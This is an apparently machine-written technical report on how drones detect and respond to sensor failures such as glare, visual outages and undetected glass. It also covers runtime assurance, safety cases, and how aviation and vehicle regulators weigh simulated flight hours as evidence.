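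If a detector checks conditions once per second, a 2% false-alarm rate means about 72 false alarms per hour of flight. A drone that landed at each one would rarely finish an inspection. If it instead slowed down for five seconds each time, it would fly slowly for about six minutes of every hour, which a customer might accept.

### Slowing down, switching and handing over

Slowing down is therefore a sensible first response. At 1 metre per second instead of 3, the courtyard drone needs 17 centimetres to stop, so it can fail to detect a wall for 4.8 seconds and still stop in time. Its images are also less blurred. A more certain or longer-lasting alarm can justify a more disruptive response, such as switching to another sensor, flying back along the route, or landing.

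Runtime assurance is a systematic way to hand control to a fallback. A complex controller, often a learned one, flies the drone most of the time. A monitor checks whether a simple controller could still keep the drone safe if it took over now, and transfers control before that stops being true. Engineers then have to verify only the monitor, the switch and the simple controller. Hodge and colleagues describe a version by Musau and colleagues that calculates which states a robot could reach within a short time and switches if any of them is unsafe.

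For a drone whose simple controller only brakes, the rule could be to switch when

measured distance ≤ v × Δ + v² / 2a

where Δ is the delay before braking begins. At 3 metres per second, with a delay of 0.2 seconds and braking at 3 metres per second squared, the switch happens at 2.1 metres.

Amazon describes a similar arrangement on its MK30. A separate computer monitors the main flight-control algorithm and, if it detects an anomaly, can switch to a backup controller and send the drone home. This protects against faults in the main algorithm, but it would not help if both controllers used the same false altitude reading, the kind behind the Pendleton crashes. Sinha and colleagues make the same objection to most existing safety filters, which assume that the drone's state is known exactly or to within a known error.

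### When the fallback needs the sensor that failed

Hovering can be an unsafe response to a lost camera image, because a drone that relies on the camera to estimate its speed will soon drift. Hovering also keeps the drone in the conditions that caused the problem.

Zhang and Jiao (2026), in *Portable Active Recovery under Timed and Position-Dependent Visual Outages*, compared two outages that look identical to the drone when they begin. In the timed outage, the images disappeared for eight seconds. In the position-dependent outage, they disappeared over a 1.35-metre stretch of the route and returned when the drone left it. All the flights were simulated, at about 0.2 metres per second. A drone that hovered and waited completed 93 of 96 flights with the timed outage and none of 96 with the position-dependent one. A drone that kept flying completed 70 with the timed outage and 69 with the position-dependent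 one.

The solution makes the drone brake and back up by about half a metre. If the images return, the darkness is confined to one place, and the drone can recover its position before crossing it. If they don't return, the drone waits and later flies on. With a map recorded before the outage, the drone completed 93 and 85 flights. Without the map, it completed 92 and 70, so backing up alone hardly helped this controller in the dark stretch. It helped a different controller more, raising its completed flights there from 78 to 83 without a map.

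Stopping kept the drone facing surfaces it had already tracked, so the tracking program could remove most of the accumulated error when the images returned, even though stopping did not slow the drift of the inertial sensors. A drone that emerged on the far side saw new surfaces, so it had nothing to match.

*Not Losing Your Way* (2026) proposes that when a drone's tracking deteriorates, it should create its own landmarks by dropping markers on the ground or marking a wall. That could help beside blank concrete, but not in darkness or glare, where the camera couldn't detect the markers either.

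Landing requires more information than hovering, including the drone's height and whether anything is below it. Sinha and colleagues therefore plan for a recovery set, a group of states in which the drone can stay safe using only the measurements that still work. A drone at rest on the ground is in such a set because it no longer needs to detect obstacles. The planner must always keep a route to a recovery set that the drone can follow without the vision network. Over a road or a glass roof, there may be no such route, so the drone has to avoid flying there or accept the risk.

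*Real-Time Out-of-Distribution Failure Prevention via Multi-Modal Reasoning* (2025) presents a planner for emergency roof landings that avoid hazards such as heat and construction work. The planner ran fast enough for a small onboard computer, but it still needs the locations of the roofs and hazards.

Amazon's "safe contingent landing" has the same dependence. According to FLYING, unexpected weather, obstacles, air traffic or, rarely, several system failures can trigger it. The MK30 drone changes from forward to vertical flight and descends slowly while, Amazon says, cameras and radar scan the ground for people, animals, buildings, poles, vehicles and unsuitable terrain. This suits an emergency caused by another aircraft, but fog or glare that causes an emergency also degrades the cameras needed to find a landing place. Radar is much less affected but usually gives a coarser picture.

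The manoeuvre has failed in good visibility too. The sky was clear during the February 2025 test with the cart at Pendleton. According to the NTSB, the MK30 hit the cart while descending and came to rest beside it, then made an unplanned climb, began to oscillate and crashed. The MK30 that clipped a cable in Waco used the same manoeuvre to land without injuring anyone. In November 2026, an Amazon drone hit power lines and a garage in suburban Detroit, as Betz (2026) reported in *Amazon delivery drone crashes onto garage after hitting cable*. Federal regulators are investigating.

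### Confident errors at glass

Every detector described here can miss a clean window. If the courtyard drone's stereo camera and lidar both measure the distance to the desk 4 metres behind the pane, their readings agree and the comparison between sensors raises no alarm. The image shows a well-lit office with plenty of features to track. If the training data included offices seen through open doors, the features are familiar, the autoencoder rebuilds the image well, and the networks in an ensemble agree on the wrong distance.

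The runtime-assurance rule fails in the same way. It switches to braking when the measured distance falls to 2.1 metres, but that distance is to the desk behind the glass. The drone would have to be 1.9 metres past the glass before it started braking.

Adding another optical sensor may not help, because it may also measure the distance to the desk behind the pane. A sonar would usually detect the pane, and its shorter reading would conflict with the other two. The monitor must then treat the conflict as a possible obstacle rather than discard the sonar reading as an outlier.

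Without such a sensor, the firm has to use information from outside the flight. It could mark every glazed wall on a map before the job, or limit the drone to 1 metre per second near any building, whether or not a monitor raises an alarm. The map works only if the drone's estimate of its position is accurate. The speed limit makes a collision less violent but does not prevent one.

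## How regulators and standards treat simulation evidence

The courtyard firm usually has to convince an aviation authority that its flights will be safe before it can fly its drone beyond the pilot's sight. It might offer a speed limit near buildings, a map of glazed walls, or 10,000 simulated flight hours without a failure. Drone rules give authorities little guidance on how to judge the simulated hours, much less than the rules for automated cars do.

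### Assurance cases

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is acceptable for a stated use in a stated environment. It consists of a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim. When the claim is about safety, engineers usually call it a safety case. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, is built around one. The courtyard firm's case might look like this:

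- **Claim:** during daylight inspections of building exteriors, the drone fails less than once in 3,300 hours.
- **Evidence:** the drone flew 10,000 simulated hours without a failure.
- **Argument:** the simulated hours were independent, they contained the same mix of conditions as customers' hours, and the simulated drone fails as often as the real one.

The last part of the argument is a claim that needs its own evidence, such as matched real and simulated flights. Reviewers call a fact that would invalidate an argument a defeater. Glass is a defeater here because the firm may have recorded all 10,000 hours honestly and still be wrong about the courtyard.

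The main weakness of a safety case is that the firm writes it and wants it to succeed. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod and its crew of 14 found that the people who prepared the aircraft's safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway, because the type had flown for 30 years. A long simulator run without failures could encourage the same assumption.

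### The proposed American rule

In August 2025, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed Part 108, a set of rules for drones that fly beyond their operator's sight. The FAA's summary (2025) describes them as "performance-based regulations", meaning they state a result and leave the method open. Manufacturers would not need the traditional type certificate, for which the agency examines a design in detail. Instead, they would declare that their drones comply with industry standards accepted by the agency, according to DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025). The FAA fact sheet adds that manufacturers would test their own aircraft against those standards and write the operating limitations.

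Pilot Institute's *Part 108 Explained* summarises the sections that matter most for a drone's sensors. Section 108.720 would require manufacturers to publish the drone's procedures and limitations. Section 108.890 would require the drone to identify and avoid environmental conditions it is not designed for. Section 108.930 would require development tests, then at least 150 flight hours to show that the drone is reliable. Even if the drone never failed in those 150 hours, they would only support an upper bound on its failure rate of about one failure per 50 hours.

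The summary lists no test that a simulator must pass. Any such test would have to come from the industry standards, so the courtyard firm can't yet know what would make a simulator acceptable.

The agency's earlier approach relied more explicitly on real flight. The FAA's (2022) criteria for certifying the Wingcopter 198, a delivery drone, required the manufacturer to demonstrate durability and reliability by flight test, within the limits set for the drone's operating environment. The manufacturer also had to describe its planned operations, including the weather. But the criteria defined adverse weather as rain, snow and icing, so a drone could meet that requirement without flying toward a low sun.

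Part 108 was not yet final at the start of December 2026. AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reports that the White House office that reviews regulations had held the final text since 10 July and the legal deadline was 7 December. FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* reports that Pete Meachum, chief of staff at the Department of Transportation, said the final rule would closely resemble the public proposal.

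### Europe's risk assessment for drones

European authorities use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) for drone flights that are too risky for the basic rules but don't require full certification. JARUS, an international group of aviation regulators, developed the method. Operators must provide more evidence as the danger to other people rises.

The operator first describes the planned flights. It then rates the risk to people on the ground, based on the drone's size and speed and the number of people below, and the risk of meeting another aircraft. The two ratings give a level from I to VI. Each level corresponds to a tolerable rate of losing control, from about once in 10 flight hours at level I to once in a million at level VI.

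The level also determines which safety objectives apply and how strong the evidence for them must be. At low assurance, the operator only has to declare that it meets an objective. At medium assurance, it must supply evidence, which for technical measures can include tests, analysis or simulation. High assurance usually requires a competent third party to check the claim.

SORA's guidance requires applicants who use simulation to justify the validity of the simulated environment. This is the right requirement for the courtyard, but SORA gives no detailed procedure for meeting it, so one authority might ask for matched flights past real windows while another might accept a few convincing pictures.

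### Guidance on machine learning in aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers training data in much more detail in its 2024 concept paper on machine learning. Applicants have to define an operational design domain for the learned component, with a stated range for each parameter, and link it to the conditions in which the whole aircraft operates. A component trained on images might have parameters for the sun's height, visibility and distance to the target.

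The data then have to be complete, covering the whole domain, and representative, containing its conditions in realistic proportions. If 10% of inspections take place in low sun, a data set with three low-sun images out of 100,000 would include the condition but underrepresent it. The paper also calls for monitoring whether inputs stay within the domain during operation, in both range and distribution.

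This guidance comes closer than any other aviation rule to addressing the causes of the courtyard crash, but it may not apply to the courtyard drone. The 2024 paper covers systems that assist people or work in a team with them, and leaves more independent automation for later. It also excludes reinforcement learning, the method used to train many of the drones described here. In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal specifications based on this work.

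### The credibility test for car simulators

EU Regulation 2022/1426 sets the conditions for approving fully automated vehicles. A manufacturer may use simulation as part of its evidence, but an annex to the regulation requires a credibility assessment of the whole chain of simulation tools. The assessment covers five properties:

- capability, or what the tools can model and the risks of relying on them
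- accuracy, or how well the results reproduce real data
- correctness, or whether the code and input data are sound
- usability, or whether the staff and procedures are good enough
- fitness for purpose, or whether the tools suit the tests and the operational design domain

The manufacturer has to state the tools' assumptions and limits, check the code, and vary the inputs to find which affect the results most. It then compares simulated results with physical measurements, using measures and tolerances it has justified in advance. For a camera, one measure could be the distance at which the system first detects a pedestrian. Finally, it estimates the remaining uncertainty. The regulation also calls for physical tests, so a credible simulator reduces the amount of test driving but doesn't replace it.

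The regulation gives an indicative target of one death in 10 million hours of operation. By the 3/N rule, demonstrating that directly would take about 30 million hours without a death, which is why regulators accept simulation. The manufacturer still chooses the tolerances, and a weak assessor could accept loose ones.

The United Nations forum that writes international vehicle rules developed much of this approach. Its guidelines for automated driving combine simulation with track tests, public-road tests, an audit of the manufacturer and monitoring of vehicles in service. Each method can expose errors in the others. If cars on the road brake late in glare but simulated ones never do, an assessor has reason to doubt every simulated result involving a low sun.

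### NASA's standard for models and simulations

NASA wrote its standard for models and simulations, NASA-STD-7009, after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. During the flight, engineers used a program called Crater to estimate the damage from a piece of foam that had struck the wing. Crater predicted deep damage to the heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because the program had usually overestimated damage. The foam was far larger than anything used to check the program, so they had no good basis for relying on its prediction or for correcting it.

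The first edition of the standard, published in 2008, rates the credibility of results on eight factors, each from 0 to 4. The factors include validation, the quality of the input data, the uncertainty of the results and the qualifications of the people involved. For validation, results score 2 if they agree with experiments on simplified problems, 3 if they agree with experiments on the problem of interest, and 4 if they agree with data from the real system in its real environment.

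The standard also requires a warning to decision-makers when someone has used a model outside its limits. If the courtyard firm followed the standard and had recorded that nobody had validated its simulator for glass, a report on the 10,000 hours would have to include that warning. Drone makers have no general duty to follow the standard.

### The courtyard drone under each set of rules

The table applies each text to the courtyard firm, treating its drone as a car where necessary.

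| Text | Would the firm have to name low sun? | Would it have to name reflective glass? | Would it have to show that the simulator reproduces them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed Part 108 | Only if it sets this as a limitation | Only if it sets this as a limitation | Depends on the industry standards |
| SORA at levels I and II | Possibly, as a condition for safe flight | Unlikely | Rarely, because a declaration is often enough |
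| EASA's machine-learning guidance | Probably | Only if it chooses wall material as a parameter | Partly, through the demands on data |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Probably | Probably not by name | Yes, if it uses the simulator as evidence for them |
| NASA-STD-7009 | As a limit of the model, if known | As a limit of the model, if known | It would have to report how far it had validated the model |

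Under SORA, the firm might need very little evidence to fly in the courtyard. If it kept the courtyard and the surrounding ground clear of people, a small drone would probably fall into level I or II, where SORA's objective on designing for adverse environmental conditions doesn't apply. This is reasonable for a method that mainly protects bystanders and other aircraft, but it gives the customer's window little protection. At higher levels, applicants can refer to DO-160, a standard for testing aircraft equipment against heat, vibration, water, dust and other stresses, but it has no test for glare in a camera.

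Low sun is easier to write into a rule than reflective glass because engineers already have terms and numbers for low sun. PAS 1883, a British vocabulary for describing where automated vehicles can operate, includes the sun's height and its position relative to the direction of travel. It lists buildings as roadside structures but has no specific entry for mirror-like walls, so a manufacturer could fill in every heading correctly without mentioning them.

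A reviewer could find what the firm left out by putting the conditions in a grid. Three sun heights and three wall materials (matt, painted metal and glass) make nine combinations, and the firm simulated only one, matt walls in even daylight. For each of the other eight, the reviewer could ask for evidence or a ban on flying in those conditions. None of the texts prescribes this grid, but EASA's demand for complete data would lead to something like it once wall material was listed as a condition.

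Section 108.890 is hard to apply to glass. If the firm excluded glazed walls from its drone's permitted conditions, the drone would have to identify those walls to avoid them, which its cameras can't do. A map of glazed walls might satisfy the rule if the FAA accepted it as a way to identify the condition. Low sun is much easier to handle, because a time-of-day limit would cover it.

### The dispute over required evidence

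The drone industry wants flexible rules and criticizes the present system, in which companies apply for individual waivers and exemptions. AUVSI's *Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, an analysis by the main American industry association, argues that this system has slowed innovation and made it hard to expand. The association favors industry standards and declared compliance over detailed instructions. At the event FedScoop covered, Keller Cliffton, chief executive of the delivery company Zipline, argued that investors need certainty about the regulatory framework. Meachum said the department wanted to avoid rules that would leave it "tied in knots" when new technology arrived.

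Glass supports this argument. A rule requiring every drone to carry a lidar would add cost and weight without solving the problem of detecting glass, and it could discourage firms from using sonar, which detects panes much better. FLYING reports that some companies consider even the design rules in the proposed Part 108 too prescriptive.

Critics object that flexibility can lead to lower standards. The Transportation Trades Department (TTD), a federation of American transport unions, argues that the proposal favours the drone industry by setting lower requirements for aircraft, pilots and managers than those for traditional commercial aviation. NBAA (2025), which represents business aviation, supports the rule's general aim but objects that approval would depend on standards still undefined. It is therefore unclear whether those standards will require real flights past glass or accept simulated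 ones.

The Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA, 2025) represents about 300,000 pilots, including tens of thousands who fly drones. According to FLYING, its response to the proposal cited the two Amazon drones that hit the same crane in Arizona as a sign of a "systemic problem". Whatever the cause, two failures at the same obstacle within minutes give a regulator reason to examine the design before hundreds of such drones fly.

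Most of the dispute, however, has been about other aircraft rather than walls or light. When the FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026, it asked about right-of-way and about devices that broadcast a crewed aircraft's position. These devices would help a drone avoid a helicopter but not a window. DroneXL (2025) reports a more relevant objection from Pilot Institute, that the proposed collision-avoidance rules leave out hazards on the ground, such as cranes.

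In its 2020 *AV Tenets*, a coalition of automated-car critics that included Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety called for a government "vision test" of what driverless cars' sensors can detect. A similar test for drones could require them to stop before hitting a clean pane of glass, set at several angles and with the sun at each height the manual allows. Manufacturers could use lidar, sonar or a map of glass walls to pass.

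This would still be a performance-based rule, because it would prescribe the result and the evidence but not the design. The two sides therefore disagree less about flexibility than about who chooses the test conditions and whether a declaration is enough. Simulation or recorded sensor data could still be sufficient evidence for many small software updates. But a manufacturer that has never flown a drone past glass has no measurements to justify skipping those flights.

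Amazon's experience with dust near Phoenix supports the critics on this point, because designing for dust was not enough without flying in it. According to Pilot Institute, Part 108 would require manufacturers to keep flight data for two years and give it to the FAA on request. That would preserve at least some evidence of surprises like Amazon's. Investigators would need the raw sensor readings as well as the flight path to trace a crash to glass, because a log of processed distances might show only open space until the impact.
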